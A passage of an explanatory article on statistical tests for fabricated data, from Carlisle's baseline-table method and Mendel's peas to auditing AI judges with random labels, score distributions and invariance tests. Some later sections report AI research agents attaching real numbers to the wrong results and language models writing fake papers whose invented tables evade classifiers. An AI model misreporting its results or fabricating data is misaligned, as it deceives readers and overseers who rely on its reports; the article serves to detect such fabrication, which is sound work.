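*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) then applied the method to trials that nobody had singled out. The study covered 72,261 means of 29,789 variables in 5,087 trials from eight journals. If every trial were honestly reported and every assumption correct, 10% would have a combined probability within 0.05 of either end of the scale. The actual figure was 15.2% for trials that had not been retracted and 43% for the 72 that had been.

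A much stricter threshold, 1 in 10,000, flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials (1.6%) and 8 of the 72 retracted ones (11%). Fujii wrote seven of those eight, so the threshold caught only one retracted trial by anyone else. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including missing ethical approval, and most of these would not show up in a baseline table. Still, these figures do not support the claim that the method detects most bad trials.

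By July 2019 journals had retracted at least ten of the flagged papers and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. The best-known was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The researchers had made a mistake in randomising participants, and they republished the trial with similar conclusions after removing the faulty data. The method had correctly detected a failure of randomisation, but there was no suggestion of fraud.

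The editor of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called the study "ethically questionable" because it could cast suspicion on innocent authors. Carlisle answered in the comments under *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, a critique by the statistician Stephen Senn. He wrote that the study had tested a model and had not accused anybody, and that most of the mismatch probably came from wrong assumptions in the model, a little from honest error, and perhaps a tiny part from fabrication.

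More recent results fit this reading. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 568 trials indexed in PubMed in February 2022. They found extreme results in 26.2% of them, where 10% was again expected. Groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 7.9%. Fabrication this clumsy is unlikely to account for a quarter of all trials, so it matters which of the method's assumptions fail and by how much.

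### Correlated variables

Stouffer's method treats the variables as independent, but tall patients, for example, tend to be heavy. If two groups happen to match in height, they will probably match in weight too, and the method counts one coincidence twice.

Brown found a clear case in a trial of a hepatitis drug for children. Its table listed three liver scores, one of which was the sum of the other two. The groups looked too different, with a combined probability of 0.00002. By Carlisle's figures, the trial was the seventh most suspicious in its journal. Without the redundant score, the probability was 0.001.

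Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, calculated how much correlation between variables distorts a test of this kind. They converted the difference between the groups on each variable to a z-score, where 0 means no difference, and added up the squares. In an honest trial, the sum should on average equal the number of variables. With ten variables and an intended false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate is 7% if every pair of z-scores has a correlation of 0.25, 15% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.75.

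Published tables rarely give the correlations. Proschan and Shaw therefore suggest assuming a higher correlation than any real trial would have, then checking whether the table still looks suspicious. They demonstrate this on one of Fujii's trials, which compared doses of a sedative in dogs. Two of the groups, with eight dogs each, looked like this before treatment (standard deviations in parentheses):

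| Variable | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 141 (15) | 143 (10) |
| Mean arterial pressure | 130 (15) | 132 (12) |
| Right atrial pressure | 5 (2) | 5 (2) |
| Mean pulmonary artery pressure | 12 (2) | 12 (2) |
| Pulmonary artery occlusion pressure | 8 (2) | 8 (1) |
| Cardiac output | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.4) |
| Diaphragm, 20 Hz | 15.5 (2) | 15.3 (1.8) |
| Diaphragm, 100 Hz | 21.1 (2) | 20.9 (2.2) |

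The squares add up to 0.26, and the expected value is 8. If the variables were independent, the probability of a sum this low would be about 1 in 100,000. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 14%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9, which Proschan and Shaw consider unrealistically high, it would be 0.55%. They conclude that the result justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud. An investigator with the individual measurements could calculate the real correlations and repeat the test with them.

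Klang and Olsson tried the same remedy on their 568 trials. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all variables lowered the share of extreme results from 26.2% to 17.1%, and 0.8 lowered it to 9.2%, just below the expected 10%. They doubt that correlations are as high as 0.8 throughout, so correlation probably explains only part of the excess.

### Rounding, skew, labels and blocks

Rounding makes groups look more alike than they were. Four of the dogs' variables have identical printed means, but two pressures printed as 5 could have been 4.6 and 5.4. Proschan and Shaw treated such pairs as exactly equal. If the missing digits were random, the sum of squares would be nearer 0.9 than 0.26, and the first of their probabilities would be about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 100,000. Carlisle's remedy is simulation when a table's means are imprecise. In 2015, a simulated version of the Fujii analysis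 reduced the number of trials with a probability below 0.00001 from 24 to 12 but did not change the overall conclusion.

Skewed data, such as lengths of hospital stay, cause a different problem because the usual formula for the p-value assumes a bell-shaped distribution. When Bland (2013) simulated skewed data in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, the p-values bunched together. This may matter less in practice. Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019) checked 13 of their own trials in *Baseline P value distributions in randomized trials* and found p-values consistent with an even spread for measured variables. Researchers can also compare suspect p-values with those from a large number of authentic trials instead of the theoretical spread, as *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* did, so that the comparison group contains the usual amount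 of rounding and skew.

Mislabelled numbers can have a larger effect than either. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, and authors often confuse the two. Brown describes a psoriasis trial whose table gave 13.0 and 12.4 years as the standard errors of the patients' ages. Carlisle took the label literally, multiplied by the square root of the group size and got standard deviations of around 80 years. With a spread that large, a normal difference in age looked suspiciously small, and the trial's combined probability was 0.006. Brown treated the figures as standard deviations and got 0.79. Labelling standard errors as standard deviations has the opposite effect and makes groups look too different. Klang and Olsson estimate that this confusion could explain 32 of their 149 extreme results, which would still leave 20.6% of trials at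 the extremes.

A single mistyped number can get a trial flagged. In an epilepsy trial, one group had a mean IQ of 92.0 on one test, and the trial's combined probability was 0.0004. Brown noticed that a mean of 103.0 would reproduce the published p-value, so somebody had probably mistyped it. Carlisle knew that the 2017 study would flag such errors and deliberately left them in, because no clear line separates an obvious typing error from a less obvious problem.

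Senn adds that few trials assign patients by a simple lottery. Many assign them in small blocks within each hospital so that both groups contain similar numbers from each one, which makes the groups more alike than a simple lottery would. Carlisle agreed but could not correct for this without individual patient data. The effect may not be large, since Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that balanced their groups on chosen characteristics and trials that did not.

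### Why yes/no variables break the method

Carlisle applied the method only to measured quantities such as age. Others extended it to yes/no variables such as sex or diabetes, using standard tests for counts. Tausk (2022) proved in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* that this extension produces false alarms.

A small case shows why. Suppose only two of 200 patients have diabetes, and researchers divide the 200 at random into two groups of 100. There are three possible outcomes:

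| Diabetics in groups 1 and 2 | Probability | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50.3% | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 24.9% | 0.497 |
| 0 and 2 | 24.9% | 0.497 |

The p-value is 1 in half of all honest trials. The naive method subtracts the p-value from 1 to measure whether groups are too alike, so it gives 0 in those trials and treats the most common outcome as impossible.

A p-value is the total probability of all outcomes at least as uneven as the observed one, so subtracting it from 1 leaves only the more even outcomes and omits the observed one. This omission hardly matters for a finely measured variable, where any exact outcome has a tiny probability, but it matters a lot for counts. Tausk shows that if a test wrongly flags groups as too uneven no more often than its threshold allows, then after the subtraction it wrongly flags groups as too even at least that often, and usually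 more often. With 100 patients per group and a 5% chance of a "yes", the false positive rate is about 38% even at very strict thresholds. Combining several variables makes the problem worse.

Tausk fixes this by counting all outcomes at least as even as the observed one. In the diabetes example this gives 0.503, which is harmless. The tester then multiplies these values across the variables and uses simulation to find how often honest trials would give a product that low.

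Tausk recalculated the probabilities behind several published suspicions in this way. The blogger Kyle Sheldrick had accused Marik and colleagues of fabricating a trial on the basis of 22 yes/no variables, guessing at odds of trillions to one. The corrected probability was 1 in 489, or 1 in 13 when the eight measured variables from the same table were included. For two trials by Cadegiani and colleagues, Brown had calculated probabilities no higher than 0.000034 and 0.000000008. The corrected values were 1 in 60 and 1 in 409. These results don't prove the trials were sound, but the probabilities are all well above the 1 in 10,000 that Carlisle used as a threshold.

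### Barnett's alternative

Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, dropped p-values altogether. For each row of the table, the test divides the difference between two groups by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic. This works for percentages as well as means. In an honest trial, the t-statistics should scatter around 0 with a spread of about 1. A statistical model estimates the probability that a table's spread is wider or narrower than it should be, and the test flags the table if that probability exceeds 95%. (Uri Simonsohn's similarity test looks for too little variation among standard deviations instead of means.)

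Barnett compared this with a test of whether a table's p-values are spread evenly, using 500 simulated trials for each situation. These are the shares of tables that each test flagged:

| Simulated tables | Even-spread test | Barnett's test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Honest, yes/no data from small trials | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, strongly correlated data | 6.4% | 11.0% |
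| Groups too different | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Groups too alike | 95.0% | 16.0% |

Barnett's test raises far fewer false alarms, except with strongly correlated data, but it misses most tables whose groups are too alike. Barnett simulated those tables by making an obvious change, copying half of the figures from one group to the other. The test has low power for such tables because a difference can't be smaller than zero, so it takes many small differences to show that groups are too alike, whereas one huge difference can show that they are too different.

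The test flagged 18.3% of 2,245 published trials as having groups that were too different and 3.6% as having groups that were too alike. Many of the most extreme cases were mistakes by the software that read the tables, or studies that were not randomised trials. Barnett recommends the test for targeted checks of suspected trials or authors.

### Summary tables and individual patients

A table of averages can hide false data even from better statistics. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. For 153 of them, he also obtained the spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. He found false data in 44% of the trials with a spreadsheet and in 2% of the others.

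The comparison is not entirely fair, because Carlisle at first asked for spreadsheets only when a trial already looked suspicious, and later mainly for those from the countries that submitted the most trials. He also decided himself what counted as false. But he could not have made some of the discoveries from a summary. One spreadsheet had repeated sequences of numbers in one group's columns, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. Three spreadsheets from the same authors included some of the same patients, with their ages, heights or weights changed.

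Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline tables with a combined probability above 0.01, so a screen at that threshold would have caught only 16%. Even that figure may be too high, because Carlisle often asked for a trial's spreadsheet after finding its baseline table suspicious. He concludes that editors should review individual patient data before they publish any trial.

Screeners now consider the baseline table along with other evidence. *Anaesthesia* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were using Carlisle's method routinely by 2019. *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage*, a review of drugs to prevent bleeding after childbirth, used a checklist called TRACT, which covers baseline characteristics and six other areas, including drop-out rates and the plausibility of the timetable. The reviewers also checked individual patient data where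 they could get them. INSPECT-SR, the checklist by Wilkinson and colleagues, is meant for people who combine trials in systematic reviews.

Forgers may adapt to Carlisle's test too. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, quotes an editorial in *Anaesthesia* whose authors thought adapting would be quite easy. The journal's editor replied that plagiarism software is also freely available, yet it still catches plagiarists every week.

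### A random-label test for judges

An AI judge has no baseline table, but a tester can create two groups of answers that differ only by chance. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

1. Take 200 answers of the kind the judge normally scores.
2. Choose 100 at random and write "Set K" above each. Write "Set M" above the other 100.
3. Have the judge score every answer separately from 0 to 10.
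4. Compare the average scores of the two sets.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the gap is then 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.21, and an honest judge will produce a gap below 0.42 about 95% of the time. A gap of 0.7 is 3.3 standard errors, and a gap that large or larger would occur by chance in about one in 1,000 batches.

Such a gap probably means either that the judge is responding to the label or that the scoring process treated the sets differently, for example because the developer updated the judge after it had scored Set K. To find out which, the tester can repeat the test with the labels hidden from the judge. If a gap of that size appears again, the scoring process is the cause.

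The sets can also be too alike. The gap in one batch will be smaller than 0.02 about 7.5% of the time, so a single small gap is not unusual. Three such batches in a row would occur about once in 2,400 tries, and twenty in a row, each with fresh answers and fresh labels, would have a probability of about 3 in 10²³. A run that long may mean that software is adjusting each set's scores to a fixed average, or that somebody has made up the results. The adjustment may be innocent, like the one in the training runs of Liu and colleagues, so the tester should use the judge's raw scores.

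Most objections to Carlisle's method are easy to answer here, because the tester has every individual score and controls the random assignment. Instead of relying on a formula, the tester can keep the scores fixed, shuffle the group labels 10,000 times, and count how many shuffles produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one. Skewed or rounded scores don't matter, since every shuffle uses the same scores. If the judge marks each answer on ten related criteria, the tester shuffles the label of the whole answer, which preserves the correlations between the criteria. Senn's point about blocks also applies, so if the tester gave both groups the same mix of easy and hard questions, every shuffle must keep that mix.

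Tausk's warning applies to judges that only pass or fail an answer. If 5% of answers fail, the two sets will have the same number of failures in about 13% of honest batches. To check whether the sets are too alike, the tester must count the shuffles with a gap smaller than or equal to the real one.

A meaningless label such as Set K is a good check of the scoring process, but few judges have a reason to favour it. The same design works with labels that might matter to a judge, such as the names of two companies. If the tester assigns the names at random, a preference for one company's name will tend to produce a gap between the two groups' scores, whatever the quality of the answers.

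### What the random labels miss

Random assignment balances every feature of the answers except the label, and this includes the features that a corrupted judge rewards. Suppose a judge adds two points to every answer longer than 300 words, and half of the answers are that long. About half of each set will be long answers, so both averages rise by about one point and the expected gap remains zero. A judge that rewards self-praise passes the test for the same reason. A judge that scores at random also passes, as does one that misgrades when it reads a certain phrase, unless that phrase happens to be the label. Shuffling company names will not reveal a judge that favours one company's product because it recognises the writing style.

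The test also has little power against small effects. If a label adds 0.2 points to a score, a batch of 200 answers will show a significant gap at the 5% level only about 16% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the tester would need about 880 answers per label. The tester can usually manage with fewer scores by having the judge score each answer twice, once under each label, so that differences in quality between answers cancel out. Testers use the same kind of pairing when they swap the order of two answers to see whether a judge favours the first.

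## Numbers that vary too little

When labels are assigned at random, a tester knows how much two sets of scores should differ by chance. Most data have no random groups, but the tester can still check whether the numbers vary as much as honestly produced numbers would.

Data are too regular when each value is possible but the whole set is improbably uniform. Data Colada, a blog that investigates behavioural research, gives an example from two experiments, with 25 and 24 participants, in which people supposedly estimated the size of a coin. In each experiment one person answered 2, four answered 3 and five answered 4, and the remaining answers were almost identical too. Both sets of answers would pass the GRIM test, but they are far too similar for two separate groups of people.

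Carlisle's method detects numbers that vary too little in randomised trials. Elsewhere, the tester needs another standard for how much the numbers should vary, which can come from a theory, a simulation or comparable data. For an AI judge, the best standard is its own earlier scores, because even uncorrupted judges strongly favour certain scores.

### Mendel's peas

In 1866 the monk Gregor Mendel published the pea-breeding experiments that founded genetics. His theory predicts simple ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, while an exact 3:1 ratio would have given 5,493 and 1,831. Chance produces a gap at least that large about six times in ten, so this result is unremarkable.

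In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher combined the results of all of Mendel's experiments with a chi-squared test. The test squares the gap between each count and its predicted value, divides by the predicted value and adds up these values. Mendel's total was about half of what chance produces on average. Fisher put the probability of such a close fit at 7 in 100,000.

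Fisher also found a place where Mendel's counts fitted the wrong prediction. Among plants that show a dominant trait, the theory predicts two hybrids for every pure-bred plant. The two kinds look the same, so Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as a hybrid if any of them lacked the trait. Each offspring of a hybrid has a 75% chance of showing the trait, so all ten will show it 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Mendel tested 600 plants this way, and about 400 should have been hybrids. He should have mistaken about 22 hybrids for pure-bred plants and counted about 378, but he reported 399.

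A count that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so it proves little by itself. But it is closer to the ratio Mendel believed in than to the ratio his method should have produced if he grew exactly ten offspring per plant.

Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". As an undergraduate in 1911, he had suggested a more innocent explanation, that Mendel might have unconsciously sorted doubtful plants in favour of the theory. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) builds a probability model that assumes unconscious bias and finds that it fits the data.

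The historian Gregory Radick, whose work the university network WUN (2015) summarises, thinks the controversy about Mendel's data is over. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon had already found the data surprising in the early 1900s, and thought that Mendel's followers were forcing highly varied plants into a few simple categories. If Weldon was right, many plants were hard to classify. A chi-squared total can show that the counts fit too closely, but not whether someone invented them or sorted doubtful plants the way they hoped.

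### Standard deviations that match too well

Mendel's theory supplied the expected counts. Most studies have no such theory, so Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, used simulation instead.

One case was a psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues on whether physical height makes people kinder. In one experiment, 45 people walked up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed level. They then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The groups poured averages of 40, 86 and 66 grams, but their standard deviations (SDs) were similar, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Simonsohn tested this similarity as follows.

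1. Measure how similar the three SDs are by taking their own standard deviation, which is 0.54.
2. Assume that the true spread is exactly the same in all three groups. This favours the authors, because real groups would probably differ somewhat.
3. Have a computer draw three random groups of 15 people with that spread and calculate their SDs.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the SDs are at least as similar as the reported ones.

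Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had SDs this similar. With 15 people per group, the standard error of an SD is about 25.11 / √30, or 4.6 grams, so SDs from genuine data would typically differ by several grams.

The paper's other two experiments gave 5.3% and 2.6%. To combine all three, Simonsohn divided each similarity measure by its standard error and averaged the results. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had SDs as similar as those in the real one.

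Simonsohn had noticed the similarity before testing it, which makes the probability look more impressive than it is, because anyone who reads enough papers will find a strange coincidence. He therefore looked at another paper by Sanna and colleagues and found a similarity with a probability below 1 in 58 billion. He also compared 17 sets of results by Sanna's group with 39 by other researchers. In all 17, the SDs were within a quarter of a standard error of each other by his measure, compared with only four of the 39.

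Simonsohn used the raw data to run a better simulation. He removed the differences between the group averages, pooled all the participants' answers, and drew new groups from the pool at random. This preserves any odd features of the real answers, so the result does not depend on assuming a bell curve. The probability for the paper was still only 0.011%.

In a second case, a study by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters and a colleague reported averages that were too similar. Six groups that the researchers expected to do well on a quiz averaged between 11.43 and 12.07 correct answers out of 20. The averages of another six groups, expected to do badly, were just as close together. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this similar. Smeesters suggested that he might have marked two questions wrongly, but Simonsohn points out that marking errors add noise, which makes averages differ more.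 An honest mistake is a good defence only if it would produce the suspicious pattern. Both cases led to university investigations, after which the researchers in charge of the suspected studies resigned.

### Missing habits

Fabricated data can also lack the irregularities that real people produce. In another study by Smeesters and colleagues, participants named the most they would pay for each of two similar T-shirts. People usually favour round prices, and in every comparable dataset Simonsohn examined, well over a fifth of the prices were multiples of five. In this study the share was about a fifth, as it would be for random numbers. Participants who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other, with a correlation of −0.67. When Simonsohn repeated the survey with the same shirts, the correlation was 0.80.

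Data Colada found similar gaps in a field experiment on honesty that covered 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers reported their cars' current mileage on a form, and the researchers subtracted an earlier reading to get the distance driven. Most people drive a moderate amount and a few drive a great deal, but in these data every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 1,313 customers had driven between 40,000 and 45,000 miles, 1,339 had driven between 45,000 and 50,000, and none had driven more than 50,000.

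The new readings also showed no sign of rounding. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, as expected when people write down large numbers, but in the new readings 17,498 was as likely as 17,500. The simplest explanation is that somebody used a spreadsheet function to add a random number between 0 and 50,000 to each earlier reading.

Even the earlier readings were partly false. The readings for the first car were in two fonts, with exactly 6,744 in each. Each of the 22 customers with four cars in the first font closely matched a customer in the second, whose reading for every car was higher by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada ran a million simulations, and none produced such similar halves. The data do not show who fabricated the false readings.

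### Last digits and first digits

A last-digit test checks whether final digits have the expected distribution. If a machine measures weights to the gram and the weights range over several kilograms, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time, which gives an expected count of 20 in 200 weights. Suppose somebody invents the weights and avoids ending them in 0 or 5 because those digits look too neat. If 0 and 5 appear eight times each and every other digit appears 23 times, the chi-squared total is 18.0. Genuine weights would give a total above 16.9 only 5% of the time.

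The mileage case shows why the tester must know where the numbers came from. Evenly spread digits are normal in a machine's readings but suspicious in numbers people write from memory. The test is also unsuitable when the instrument rounds its readings or the values cover only a few units.

Benford's law predicts that a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Low first digits are more common because growing quantities spend longer at them. A town that grows by a fixed percentage each year takes much longer to go from 10,000 people to 20,000 than from 90,000 to 100,000. The law works for quantities that range over several powers of ten, such as town populations or invoice totals, but not for adults' heights or scores from 1 to 10. An uncorrupted judge that gives mostly 7s and 8s to decent answers will produce scores that don't fit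 Benford's law.

### The numerical habits of judges

Honest judges fail other simple tests of regularity because they have favourite numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this preference by asking models for random numbers within the scoring range. The models chose some numbers more often than others, and their preferences depended on the model, the task and the range. The researchers corrected the models' scores by lowering the probability of each model's favourite numbers.

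This helped on some tasks. When the models judged how similar two sentences were, their average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72, although one of the five models accounted for most of the gain. When they judged chatbot answers, the correlation barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138. A preference for certain numbers therefore explains only part of these judges' inaccuracy.

Some judges avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies score 597 drawings of clock faces, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The set had about 100 drawings at each score from 0 to 5, so an accurate judge would use all six scores about equally. The models gave too many 1s and 4s and too few 0s and 5s. Neither showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples nor taking the clinical terms out of the prompt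 removed the effect. The best image classifiers trained on human-scored drawings came much closer to the true distribution, so the drawings were not the cause.

Other judges give scores that cluster at the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions from several benchmarks and then score its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 cases. This need not be bias, because many of the answers were correct and deserved full marks.

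Kim and colleagues then changed only the scale and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

| Scale | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 82.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
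| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

The answers were the same in every row. Across all the alternative scales and six benchmarks, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on the 0–5 scale. Some of this may be noise from scoring an answer twice, but noise would not lower an average over 500 answers by 7.5 points.

The judge's tendency to give familiar numbers explains some of the largest shifts. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That converts to only 80 out of 100, while a 5 on the ordinary scale converts to 100. Telling the judge to give excellent answers the maximum score reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a mathematics benchmark, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

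Judges' scores can also shift after changes less unusual than using a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the order in which a rubric listed its five scores, and 19–28% of GPT-4o's scores changed. Replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals changed 16–23%. Newer and larger judges are often steadier, but Kim and colleagues found some sensitivity to the scale in every judge they tested.

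An honest judge's scores have no general distribution that they should follow. A tester who expects evenly spread scores will flag almost every judge. A sensible test compares a judge's scores with its own earlier scores on the same kind of answers, given with the same prompt, scale and model version.

### A comparison with earlier scores

In a made-up example, a judge has scored 10,000 answers from 1 to 5, and the tester wants to check two new batches of 200.

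| Score | Share of earlier scores | Expected in 200 | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 20% | 40 | 44 | 34 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 | 97 | 140 |
| 5 | 20% | 40 | 42 | 20 |

A naive test compares batch A with an even spread of 40 of each score. This gives a chi-squared total of 132, so the test flags the batch as highly irregular. Evenly spread scores would give a total above 9.5 only 5% of the time. Comparing the batch with the judge's earlier scores instead gives a total of 1.8, which is normal.

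Batch B has a total of 36.7 when compared with the earlier scores. A total that high would occur by chance in about one in five million batches. The judge gave far more 4s than usual and fewer of every other score.

The judge may still be sound, because the new answers may be more alike than the old ones. To find out, the tester can keep a fixed set of old answers and have the judge score them again alongside each new batch. If the old answers get the usual spread of scores, the narrow spread probably comes from the new answers. If the old answers also get too many 4s, something about the judge has changed, perhaps because the developer updated the model or edited the prompt.

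Scores can also match their past distribution too closely. If a batch had exactly the expected counts of 4, 16, 40, 100 and 40, the tester should be suspicious for the same reason Fisher was. An exact match would occur in about 1 in 9,000 honest batches. The scores could have been invented or automatically adjusted, as could randomly labelled sets that are too alike.

These calculations assume that the 200 answers are independent. If they are eight answers to each of 25 questions, the answers to an easy question will all tend to score high, and honest batches will vary more than the formula predicts. The tester can then run a simulation like Simonsohn's that draws whole questions, with all eight scores, from the earlier data.

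The comparison can only detect change. A judge that has always rewarded length already has that bias in its earlier scores, so it passes. Nor will the test notice a judge that wrongly gives a 5 to two answers out of 200. (Scores that separate into two clusters are a different warning sign, more relevant to conditional corruption.)

People who invent a table can see all of it and adjust the numbers until it looks right. A judge that scores each answer in a separate request has no access to its other scores, so it cannot balance them in this way. If its scores are too uniform, either a habit affects each score, such as favouring one number, or the scores were changed afterwards. A judge that scores a whole batch in one request is more like a person inventing a table.

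### Forgers who know the rules

All these tests rely on fabricators making mistakes. Simonsohn writes that to fabricate data undetectably, someone must know both what real data of that kind look like and how much they vary by chance. The hot-sauce data did not vary as chance would make them. The mileage data came from a proper random number generator but did not look like anything real drivers would report. AI models are trained on text about both subjects, so they might fabricate data better than people do.

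For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers on language technology, with tables of invented results, and compared them with 1,012 real papers. The fake tables were too regular. They repeated values more often, had more columns that rose or fell steadily, and used fewer decimal places. The researchers also used a language model to measure how predictable each table's headings and digits were. The fake tables' headings were quite typical of real papers, but their digits were unusual for tables with such headings.

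A classifier trained on these features caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught only 21.8% of the papers by the newer GPT-5.2 at the same false positive rate. If 2% of all papers were fake, about 26% of the papers it flagged would be fake if the fakes came from GPT-4o, but only about 8% if they came from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may generate more realistic numbers, or the classifier may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o. Either way, the detection rate depends heavily on which model produced the table. The researchers had not asked either model to evade detection.

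AI models do not always apply the rules they have learned. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a manuscript to review, along with a dataset in which every result ended in the same digit. Of the benchmark's 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code detected the identical digits. The same model in different software listed several lesser faults but missed this one. This was a single task, and newer models may do better. However, a short program would always catch such a pattern, and twenty random digits would all match only once in 10¹⁹ tries, so it makes sense to run digit checks as code rather than rely on an AI reviewer.

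Many false numbers in AI-written research are real numbers attached to the wrong result. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, sampled 211 numerical results from papers by AI research agents and tried to trace them to the agents' own files. They found that 53 lacked proper support, and 47 of those were real numbers from the files that belonged to a different result. After weighting to represent all the results in those papers, such numbers made up 81% of the unsupported results. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the older method's score as the new method's. A number reported as computing overhead was taken from a line that recorded how many seconds a step took. The other six numbers were not in the files, although the agents may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

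Searching the files for each number is a poor check because it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the file. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correctly reported. Most of the results it could not certify were also correct, so failing to trace a number is not evidence that it is false.

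Tests of regularity are unlikely to catch such errors, since the misplaced numbers come from real experiments and have natural digits and variation. A software fault could similarly move all of a judge's scores down one row, so that each answer gets the score of the answer above it and the first gets the score of the last. The batch would still have the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, and its distribution would match the judge's earlier scores as well as before, even though the scores would no longer reflect the quality of the answers beside them. The tester has to check individual answers to find the fault, for example by having the judge score some of them again.

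## Verdicts that should survive an irrelevant change

A tester learns more from rescoring an answer after changing something that should not affect the grade, such as the line spacing. This is an invariance test, and the verdict should stay the same. In a directional test, the tester makes the answer worse and checks that the score falls.

If a pass/fail verdict flips after an irrelevant change, one of the two verdicts is wrong, because both versions deserve the same grade. The formula for two judges that disagree therefore applies here too. If a judge flips on a share f of the answers, its average accuracy over the two versions is at most 1 − f/2.

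### Why a judge needs both tests

A judge can pass every invariance test without being accurate, for example by giving every answer a 7. Something similar happened in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), where six judges assessed 300 chatbot responses in fields such as finance and hiring, in English and five translations. GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages. But Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the English responses unsafe and the other judges did not, so at least one judge was badly wrong.

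A directional test catches a judge that always gives the same score only if it requires the score to move. A judge that always gives a 7 would pass the toxicity test by Ludwick and Hsiao, which a judge fails only if its score drops. They also test for dynamic range, which a constant judge lacks. A tester who relies on a directional test alone should set a minimum drop.

### Origins in software testing

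Both tests come from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when nobody knows the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network, but the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the right distance. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route, run the program from the start to that point and from there to the destination, and check that the two distances add up to the total.

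Swapping the start and destination can change the distance in a network with one-way streets, so the tester has to understand the problem before calling a change irrelevant. A pass also proves little, since the program could return the same wrong distance in both directions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define the rule being checked as a necessary property of a correct program, so only a violation is conclusive.

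In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to language software and introduced the terms "invariance test" and "directional expectation test". One system they tested was a Google product that rates how positive a text is. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, changed 20.8% of its predictions. Adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines should never raise the rating, but it did so noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

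### The repetition baseline

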